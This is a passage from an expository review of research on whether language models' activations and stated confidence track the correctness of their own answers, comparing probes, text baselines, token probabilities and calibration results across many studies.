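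Researchers can test such explanations by giving the same prediction task to a system that has only the suspected cue, such as a classifier that receives the question but not the activations. Another test is to collect cases in which the cue does not predict whether the answer is correct.

### Difficulty that shows in the question

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass the tests. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and reaches an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reaches 0.657. To stop the probe from using length, the procedure first subtracts the part of each activation dimension that a linear function of length can predict. This deals with length reasonably well, but length is only one sign of a hard task, and a programmer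 judging difficulty would look first at what the task asks for.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) use a tougher baseline, a TF-IDF classifier that takes only the words of the prompt as input and gives rare words more weight. They pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for passing them in advance. It covers five models and six tiers of questions, three of factual recall and three of mathematics, with 500 questions in each of the 30 combinations. All five models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, although the paper calls them five architectures.

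The study's probes predict answer consistency, not correctness. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers, measured how much they differed in meaning, and labelled the question inconsistent if the spread was above the median for its combination. They then found the depth at which a probe on the prompt first reached an AUROC of 0.65 in predicting this label. On average, this was 7% of the way through the layers for factual questions and 28% for mathematics. The early signal on factual questions may reflect only the words in the question, because the word-based classifier scored higher than the probe at that depth in nine of the eleven factual combinations that passed the study's checks. The result therefore doesn't establish that a model registers almost at once whether it can recall a fact.

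The probes do better deeper in the network, with a mean of 0.88 at the best layer on factual questions, against 0.81 for the word-based classifier. This comparison favors the probes, because the best layer was picked from 21 and the study's checks had already removed any combination in which no layer beat the word-based classifier. The difference in depth between recall and mathematics is also less certain than it appears from the averages. The planned test used five depths and passed only narrowly (a stricter permutation test gave p = 0.052). Ghosh and colleagues designed the version with 21 depths after seeing that result. Removing one set of school arithmetic problems also shrinks the gap from 21 to 13 percentage points.

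A word-based classifier can miss difficulty that only a competent reader would notice, so another language model makes a better baseline. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using three models of similar size (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B). Some probes read the target's own activations, and others read a different model's activations for the same question. If the target has information about itself that other models lack, probes on its own activations should predict better. On the full test sets, they had little advantage. Probes on the other models' activations did about as well for two of the three targets on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics.

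One explanation is that the models succeed and fail together. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a sign that Gemma will succeed is also a fair sign that Llama will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The target model's own activations now did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but still had no advantage in mathematics.

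The factual result is the best evidence that these probes detect something specific to the model, and it is clearer than the small differences that Kadavath and colleagues found between their two models. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. On most questions, signs that the other model will succeed also predict that the target will succeed, and the outside probe has learned this pattern. The pattern reverses on the disagreements, where one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so the outside probe would do worse than the target's own probe even if only the other model carried information about its own success. The gap appears in every pairing, so all three models probably carry some of this information, but part of the 5% advantage comes from the reversal. Both kinds of probe also did much worse on the disagreements than on the full sets.

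*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3 8B fine-tuned on questions, answers and marks from several other models to predict whether each model's answers are correct. Ashuach and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that it performs about as well as probes built for a single model. This suggests that most of what predicts an error is available to any well-informed outside observer.

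Comparing two answers to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a comparison for Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. The probe read the activations early in the response, before the answer appeared in the text. Over all held-out answers, it beat a TF-IDF classifier that read the visible text by 0.131. Among answers to the same question, the probe scored 0.655 and the text classifier 0.611, and the interval for the difference includes zero (−0.035 to 0.124). Much of the probe's advantage seems to come from telling questions apart.

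Another result from Ouro supports this. A second probe was trained to predict which option the response would choose. On the 155 wrong responses, it predicted the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option actually chosen only 17.4% of the time. At this stage, the activations seem to reflect the usual answer to the question more than the course of the particular response.

### Familiarity with the subject

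*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Training text mentions Barack Obama and Chicago together so often that a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but the model uses the same association when it correctly connects him with the city in other sentences. If it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", however, it is guessing, because it has learned nothing about her.

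To separate these errors, Cheang and colleagues ran LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For every wrong answer, they blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning it depended on what the model had learned about the subject. They classed the other errors as unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

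They then tested how well several signals separate right answers from each type of error. The table gives the AUROC.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

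Page views contain no information about the model, yet they predict unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe does. Most errors on an ordinary set of questions are unassociated, so a high AUROC there is weak evidence that a probe detects falsehood. On associated errors, page views are useless and the probe is weak. Refusal training was also less effective on associated errors. After training on errors of the same type, LLaMA refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 33% of new associated ones.

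Part of this result follows from how the errors were sorted. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for relying on the subject as heavily as right answers do, so the two were bound to show some internal similarity. They acknowledge this for the flow of attention. They also report that disturbing the activations at the subject and at the last token affects right answers and associated errors alike. Still, the probe's score of 0.69 is above the chance level of 0.5, and the probe finds something in LLaMA's associated errors that neither the answer's probability nor the subject's fame contains.

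Associated errors make up only 16% of LLaMA's errors here, but they matter more on the subjects people ask about most. For the most viewed group of subjects, 52% of answers were right and 14% were associated errors. If a user threw out every unassociated error using a perfect detector, about one in five of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

### Consistency without correctness

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, provide the most direct test of whether a confidence signal follows correctness or merely consistency. They used multiple-choice questions that the models answer without reasoning first, so both quantities can be calculated exactly from the probabilities the model gives to the options. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option. Consistency is

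Con = 1 − H(p) / log M

where *M* is the number of options and *H(p)* is the entropy of their probabilities. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

Suppose a model gives four options the probabilities 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −0.94 ln 0.94 − 3 × 0.02 ln 0.02, or 0.058 + 0.235 = 0.293. Since ln 4 is 1.386, the consistency is 1 − 0.293 / 1.386 = 0.79. The accuracy is 0.94 if the favoured option is right and 0.02 if it is wrong, but the consistency is 0.79 in both cases.

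Yax and colleagues trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy before answering. The questions came from five datasets: four- and ten-option versions of MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), four- and ten-option versions of a set of generated arithmetic problems, and MedMCQA (medicine). They split each dataset into training and test questions by topic instead of at random. For example, the medical models trained on 18 specialties and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. A linear probe at the end of the network produced the confidence, and training adjusted both the probe and a small set of extra weights inside the network.

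Before training, Yax and colleagues asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. They point out that the two figures differ in the method of asking as well as in training. Because of the extra weights, the 0.73 also measures what a network can learn to compute about itself, rather than what a probe would find in the unmodified activations.

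For Qwen3.5 9B on the medical questions, the trained confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with consistency. It was high on many questions where the model firmly preferred a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the rate of random guessing, although accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On the academic and medical datasets, the correlation with consistency was higher than the correlation with accuracy by an average of 0.12 across the ten models.

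A short calculation shows why training for accuracy could produce this. Suppose that the probability a model gives to an option is also the chance that the option is right. Each option *i* then has probability *p_i* of being the correct one, in which case the accuracy is *p_i*, so the expected accuracy is

Σ p_i²

In the example, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.94² + 3 × 0.02² = 0.88. This sum depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, and with four options it can't be less than 0.25. A network that can't tell which option is right therefore does best, on average, by reporting something close to consistency, scaled down if the model tends to be overconfident. This account predicts the 25% floor in the medical results.

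The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and at 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test questions. The test problems were multiplications of a number of up to five digits by a single digit, and the training problems included harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions with single digits. When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on academic and medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again. Across all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from its nearest training questions, the more confidence resembled consistency rather than accuracy. Distance was measured with a separate embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together.

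They describe consistency as a first-person signal, which the model can read from its own state on any question. Accuracy on familiar questions is closer to third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model succeed and fail. GPT-3 could have learned something similar in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, whose targets were average scores for each type of problem. But a correlation of 0.99 within a single category of multiplication is very high for a record of past performance. Training may have taught the network some arithmetic. Working out the right product would help it give low confidence to a strongly favored wrong one, and the targets for 108,000 training problems carry information about which options are right. The trained network can no longer answer questions, so the experiment does not show whether it learned arithmetic.

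A probe at the end of the network might pick up consistency trivially, because the final activations determine the probabilities of the options. Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and the close match to accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared. But on the academic and medical questions the probe still favored consistency as strongly as before, so it was not just picking up the output probabilities.

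Agreement among sampled answers can still be useful. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three kinds of confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers had the best Brier score, 0.147, compared with 0.152 for the internal probe and 0.171 for stated confidence. But agreement had the worst ECE, 0.068, compared with 0.033 for stated confidence. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy after calibration, and its resolution was half that of agreement.

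The pooled correlation between the models' raw stated confidence and the internal signal was 0.086. The paper's introduction also applies this figure to agreement among samples, but the appendix reports it only for the internal signal. After calibration separately for each combination of model and tier, the correlation rose to 0.83, mostly because the calibrated values reflect how hard each tier is for each model. Someone who pooled easy and hard sets after this step could wrongly conclude that the two signals agree about individual questions.

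The model's stated confidence was inconsistent across formats. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between these formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the threshold of 0.60 they had set in advance. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the model chose to pass on 26.8% of those questions. Their hypothesis that stated confidence is stable therefore failed, as did their hypothesis that the three signals differ in ECE. The hypothesis about depth had partial support. They found no support for the hypothesis that particular features of a question explain the disagreements between signals. They could not compare a base model with its chat version because the base model used almost only two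 of the five labels.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe on a model's activations identified questions with varied answers much better than questions with consistent errors. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from four models and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. The probe identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but its AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

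### Whether probes carry over to other tasks

If models had a general signal of correctness, a probe trained on one task should work on others. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, sentiment and common-sense reasoning, and tested them on the rest. Most scored above chance, though the measure also counted a probe as successful if it reliably ranked wrong answers above right ones. The probes scored little better than a baseline that used only the model's output scores for the answer tokens. They worked mainly across tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness.

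*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions of probes trained on seven datasets, mainly using Qwen2.5 7B. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes with more similar directions transferred better between tasks (a correlation of 0.59). Probes transferred within a group of three sets of factual questions, while biology and mathematics were outside this group. A probe trained on six tasks together did not work well on the seventh, and neither did the best weighted combination of the other six directions.

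The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong for some of these results. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above that and would suggest that the tasks have something in common, even if it is too little for a useful probe. Either way, a probe trained on trivia can't be relied on to detect errors in biology.

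Some results on a shared direction are more encouraging. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) proposes training on a much wider range of datasets and reports evidence for a shared representation of truthfulness. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found a direction that transferred to other datasets after training on trivia alone. The direction is the average activation at the end of questions the model would go on to answer correctly, minus the average for those it would get wrong. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier given only an OpenAI model's embedding of the question. The table averages their AUROC figures over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All the methods except stated confidence were trained on TriviaQA.

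| Test questions | Direction in the activations | Classifier on the question's text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

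On trivia, the text classifier is slightly better, so a test on trivia alone would have given no reason to look inside the model. But on other factual questions, the direction in the activations stays accurate while the text classifier does not. This is good evidence that the direction captures more than quirks in how one dataset words its questions. However, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence beat the direction on simple arithmetic, 0.91 to 0.84, and neither method could predict success on GSM8K.

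Transfer from trivia to birth years and cities can rule out a cue peculiar to one dataset, but it can't distinguish correctness from something equally general, such as familiarity. The individual cases that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list for Mistral 7B look rather like familiarity. The right answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A wrong birth year for A. A. Milne, off by ten years, was also among the highest scores, while a right one for the actor Jim Carter was among the lowest. Consistency would also carry over, as the experiments by Yax and colleagues show, and the comparison includes neither token probabilities nor repeated answers.

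This helps reconcile the conflicting results on transfer. The part of the signal that transfers between tasks appears to be roughly what consistency and familiarity already provide, which is why Orgad and colleagues found so little left after subtracting a baseline built from the output scores. The rest depends on labelled answers from similar tasks.

### The sceptical case, and what it leaves unexplained

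A sceptic can build a general argument from these findings. A model has no access to the world, only to what training left in its weights. If the training text repeated a falsehood as often as it repeats most truths, the model would learn and retrieve it in the same way as a truth, and give it as consistently. Nothing inside the model would then mark it as false. A probe can still learn from labels that the model does badly on certain kinds of question, but the researchers supplied that knowledge, and it will not extend to other kinds. If the argument is right, probes will miss errors the model makes consistently, an outside observer will judge the model's answers about as well as a probe of its activations, and any signal that transfers will amount to familiarity or consistency. All three predictions have come true to a considerable extent. Yax and colleagues similarly conclude that the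 model may be unable to detect errors it makes consistently.

The argument is very strong for errors about which the model has no contrary information. If all of a model's training text said that sotorasib targets G12D, no reading of its activations could reveal the mistake. But models do have contrary information about many of their errors. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" was almost certainly also trained on text saying he was born in Honolulu. Its weights contain both the true fact and the false association. The false association determines the output, but the true fact may still leave a trace that a probe can find.

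There is evidence for such traces. Orgad and colleagues had a probe choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Difficulty and familiarity with the subject are the same for all 30, so neither can help the probe choose. The probe's choices raised accuracy on all three tasks they examined, by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions. In one of these groups, the model mostly gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. Choosing the most frequent answer fails on such questions by definition, so the probe must have used something other than frequency.

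*Inside-Out* (2025) describes more extreme cases, in which a model fails to produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts even though an internal score ranks that answer above every wrong candidate. By a broader count, it finds that on an average of 7.2% of questions the score ranks the right answer first but the model is extremely unlikely to generate it. These cases would not occur if the score only measured how readily the model gives an answer.

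In these results, someone has to put the right answer in front of the model before the activations can favour it, which matters for the proposal to build models that report their own uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues read the activations at the tokens of the answer, while Yax and colleagues and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read them before the model had answered. In the medical experiment, the question included the options, yet the trained confidence still followed consistency on unfamiliar topics. A probe that reads the answer could also learn which kinds of answer tend to be right, such as specific names instead of vague descriptions. Applying the selection test to a new domain with the probe unchanged would show how much of the gain comes from learning such patterns.

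### When a signal deserves to be called a belief

A successful probe does not necessarily read what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that a representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The criteria were developed for beliefs about the world, but they apply equally well to a model's supposed belief that its own answer is right.

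The accuracy criterion requires the representation to be right reasonably often on questions one would expect the model to get right. Most of the probes here meet it on the tasks that supplied their training labels but do much worse on associated errors, so an average over all questions can hide a failure.

Coherence requires the representation to be logically consistent. If it marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false, and its confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to no more than one. According to Azizian and colleagues, an earlier paper by the same two philosophers tested this on probes that distinguish true from false statements. Adding negations to the statements lowered the probes' accuracy by roughly 20%. A probe that responds to familiar pairings of names would probably fail this way, because "Paris is not in France" contains the same pairing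 as "Paris is in France".

An internal signal of correctness is uniform only if the same representation tracks correctness across subjects. Probes seldom transfer from facts to mathematics, which is strong evidence against a single signal of this kind. There could still be a narrower signal for factual recall, since probes do transfer between factual datasets, and Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations have an advantage on factual recall.

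A model uses a representation only if its behavior depends on that representation, and a probe's predictions alone cannot establish that. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when models replied "I don't know", their activations lay at the low end of the correctness direction, lower than for ordinary wrong answers. This correlation does not show that the models relied on that direction. The steering experiments by Ferrando and colleagues are evidence of use, but steering affected refusals far more than what the model said about its own knowledge.

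## How a model produces a stated confidence, and how far it departs from the internal signal

A model may encode information about its own errors that its stated confidence does not reflect. The simplest way to look for this gap is to compare the stated confidence with the token probability of the answer, since anyone who runs an open model can obtain both.

### Thirty models compared

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with an internal signal in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, ranging from judging grammar to academic multiple choice. The internal signal was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled so that the probabilities of the permitted options add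 up to one.

They measured calibration and two kinds of agreement between token probability and stated confidence. Association, measured by correlation, is whether the two signals rise and fall together from question to question, and magnitude agreement is how close their values are. Suppose three answers have token probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the model states 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The correlation is perfect, although every stated value is 0.3 above the token probability. Which signal is better calibrated depends on how many of the answers are right.

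On individual questions, the correlation between the two signals averaged only 0.135. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both signals within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.48. Much of this higher correlation comes from the difference between base models, which are plain next-token predictors, and instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and tend to be high on both signals. The correlation between the averages was 0.26 among base models alone and close to zero among instruction-tuned models.

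| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated confidence and token probability, by question | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two, both on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be chance (p = 0.054), and the difference in distance is barely significant. The difference in calibration is very clear. Instruction-tuned models state higher confidence without the accuracy to justify it.

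Instruction tuning may not explain all of this difference, because the two groups had different prompts. The base models' prompts included two worked examples with confidence scores, while the instruction-tuned models had a system prompt that specified the format. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores in such examples shift the scores a model gives. An example with a moderate score could therefore make a base model look less overconfident for reasons unrelated to its training.

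Much of the variation in correlation depends on how widely the scores are spread. A model that gives 9 out of 10 to everything can't show any correlation, whatever its internal state. Larger base models gave more varied scores than smaller ones, and their correlations were higher. In larger instruction-tuned models, the token probabilities were often all near 1, which left little variation for the stated confidence to match. A wider spread went with a higher correlation but also with a larger distance between the signals, so it doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a lossy channel, in which many internal states can produce the same number.

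Changing the prompt mostly raised or lowered the scores. Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks before the question all raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. Telling the model to reflect the probabilities in its final layer did not significantly improve the correlation. The evidence that the correlation is stronger on easy tasks is weak. Across the eight tasks, the trend is indistinguishable from zero unless one excludes a task about humorous misspellings of names, on which accuracy was low but the correlation was high.

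On two tasks with free-form answers, the comparison used semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The association was usually stronger in the instruction-tuned models, and it was stronger for trivia questions than for questions about a conversation.

Stated confidence scores can still help rank answers. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence scores from 0 to 10 was right 78.3% of the time. Asking for a score may also have changed the answers, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain.

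### Calibration of the leading commercial models

Outsiders can't read the activations of most commercial models, and developers seldom report calibration figures, so the best evidence comes from benchmarks that ask for a confidence with every answer. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that Scale AI compiled with the Center for AI Safety. Scale AI's results page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reports a root-mean-square calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. This resembles ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

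An encyclopedia article also called *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results of 18 February 2026. The table gives some of them.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 34.4 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 |

A model that claimed 96% confidence in every answer and got 46% right would have a calibration error of 50, the same as Gemini's. These figures describe the leading models as of February, and newer ones have come out since. Calibration had not simply improved along with accuracy. In August 2025, Scale AI already listed a model with 20% accuracy and a calibration error of 34, lower than that of any model in the table.

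The benchmark probably exaggerates how overconfident models are on ordinary questions. Its organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance when it was multiple choice. Even a generally well-calibrated model will look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The effect should be weaker for models newer than those used in the screening, but such questions may be deceptive for any model. Some of the official answers are also wrong, and a FutureHouse investigation suggested that this could be true of about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Marking right answers as wrong inflates the calibration error, although these two subjects are too small a part of the test to explain gaps of 50 points.

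### One rating followed through the network

Stated confidence that correlates only weakly with token probability could still reflect some other internal signal. Kumaran and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 27B by tracing how the model produces a confidence rating.

Suppose Gemma has answered "G12C" to the question about sotorasib. In their set-up, the next prompt would contain the question, this answer, a line break, instructions for choosing a confidence class such as "Almost certain", and a final colon, after which the model writes the class. In a transformer of this kind, each position can draw only on earlier positions. At the line break, the model has therefore processed the question and the answer, but not the request for a rating.

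This lets us distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that the model works out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer from the final colon. The second is that it evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result at the line break, and retrieves it if asked for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues intervened at both positions in several ways, each of which shows something different.

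Steering shows that a position can influence the rating. Vectors for high and low confidence had the most effect at the line break in layers 21 to 25, and at the final colon in layers 30 to 35. This order fits the idea that the model stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it at the colon. But steering can put the model in a state it might not have reached by itself, so an effect at a position does not show that the model normally relies on it.

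For activation patching, the researchers replaced the answer tokens with an average over other answers, which made confidence fall to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break recovered part of the original confidence, most strongly at layer 25, while restoring the token after it recovered almost none. The line break therefore holds enough information to recover some of the rating even when the answer itself is unreadable. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of the confidence, but this is less informative because the model computes the rating directly from those activations.

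Ablation tests whether the model needs the information. Kumaran and colleagues left the answer intact and replaced the activations at one position with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. Doing this at either the line break or the colon disrupted the rating only partly, so the model must have other routes to the rating, or copies of the information in other layers.

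These tests don't rule out that the line break stores the content of the answer and that later layers work out the confidence from it. The swap experiment addresses this by replacing the activations at the line break in a question the model was sure about with those from a question it was unsure about. The stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with the same confidence had no such directional effect. The swaps therefore transferred the level of confidence, since the answers had nothing else in common that would explain the direction of the change.

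To trace the connections, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the strongest effect in layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed up to 21%, in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

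Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model does not compute its confidence from scratch at the colon. The evidence for this is good, but the direct route from the line break explains only a minority of ratings. With the original, longer prompt, blocking this route had no effect, and they suggest that the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. Those tokens all come after the answer, and many come after the start of the request, so some of the evaluation could take place there. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage and retrieval as the dominant route, not the only one.

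The same pattern around the line break appeared with mathematics and academic questions, and in Qwen2.5 7B. It also appeared in most tests on Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning first. Ablating the line break had little effect in Magistral, apparently because the reasoning text contained other copies of the signal.

### Why token probability does not explain the stored signal

The stored signal seems to contain more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. They also steered, patched and ablated the activations at the colon just before the answer, where the probabilities of the answer's first token are determined. None of these interventions changed the rating, though they should have if the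 rating were a direct readout of the signals that generated the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model performs a richer evaluation of whether the answer fits the question. On the trivia questions, however, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token probability. The additional variation in the ratings did not make them more accurate than token probability, so it is not obvious what that variation consists of.

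### Commitment or correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that much of the variation in stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. In the experiment, a model answers a question and rates its confidence. Later, in a separate prompt, it sees the answer again and chooses whether to commit to it or abstain. A fictitious user will see the answer if the model commits and "I don't know" if it abstains. The first stage does not mention this choice.

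The main analysis covers four models that answered without reasoning first (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and the other was MMLU-Pro. For every signal, Kumaran calculated

gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

A positive gap means the signal predicts the model's later decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The token probabilities in this comparison are calibrated on separate questions.

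| Signal from the first stage | Median gap | Combinations of model and question set with a gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence class | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Confidence from 0 to 100 | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Calibrated token probability | +0.018 | 2 of 8 |

The numerical ratings cover only seven combinations because Gemma 4 gave a rating of 100 to more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers.

These gaps do not yet show that stated confidence is about something other than truth, because a perfectly calibrated model could have a larger one. Such a model could give half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and abstain on every answer it rates at 0.6. Its confidence would predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but would predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because 10% of the answers at 0.9 are wrong and 60% of those at 0.6 are right. The gap of 0.30 is larger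 than any behind the table. Any graded signal will predict a decision made from it better than it predicts an outcome that also depends on chance.

Kumaran therefore compares two accounts, both of which produce a positive gap:

- stated confidence = truth signal + noise
- stated confidence = truth signal + commitment signal

In both accounts, the model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. The commitment signal in the second account is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

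To decide between the noise and commitment accounts, Kumaran uses calibrated token probability as a stand-in for the truth signal, fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from it, and keeps only the differences from the line. If the line predicts 0.7 for an answer and the model states 0.9, the difference is +0.2. According to Kumaran, these differences should predict nothing if the noise account is right, and should predict abstention but not correctness if the commitment account is right.

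For the confidence classes, the remainder predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at about chance, with a median of 0.49. The pattern held after further controls for correctness and each question's difficulty. Another prompt, which omitted the usual caution about committing, gave a similar separation between stated confidence and token probability.

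This is strong evidence that the rating and the later decision share a component that has little to do with correctness. It is weaker evidence that the component is a readiness to commit, because the test depends on where the noise enters. If noise affects only the number the model reports, the remainder should predict nothing. But the model may base both the rating and the decision on a single estimate of whether its answer is right, and that estimate may often be wrong. When the estimate is too high, the model would give a high rating and later commit, whether or not the answer is right. The remainder would then contain the error in the estimate and predict commitment without predicting correctness, which matches the observed result.

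Kumaran gives weight to several cases in which the remainder's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, meaning that a higher remainder went with more wrong answers. Subtraction can also cause this. If stated confidence and token probability mainly share something like consistency, then removing the shared part also subtracts information about correctness that only token probability contained. Kumaran allows that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and makes the narrower claim, which the results support, that it is organized more around the model's behavior than around the truth.

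Four reasoning models, tested on up to four question sets each, gave similar gaps. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The comparison with token probability is less useful here because a reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before writing it, so the final token probabilities reflect little of its earlier uncertainty. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations that allowed a comparison.

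Kumaran also read the activations of Gemma 4 just after the answer, before the choice between committing and abstaining appeared in the context. One linear probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted correctness with 0.66. At the end of the question, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of the information about the decision appears once the model has answered. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. Values along the decision direction fell into two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma abstained.

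The model's activations should predict its decision (0.94) better than its correctness (0.66), because the model computes the decision from them, while correctness also depends on facts that the model may not know. The two clusters are more interesting than this difference because they suggest that something close to a decision exists before the model is asked for one.

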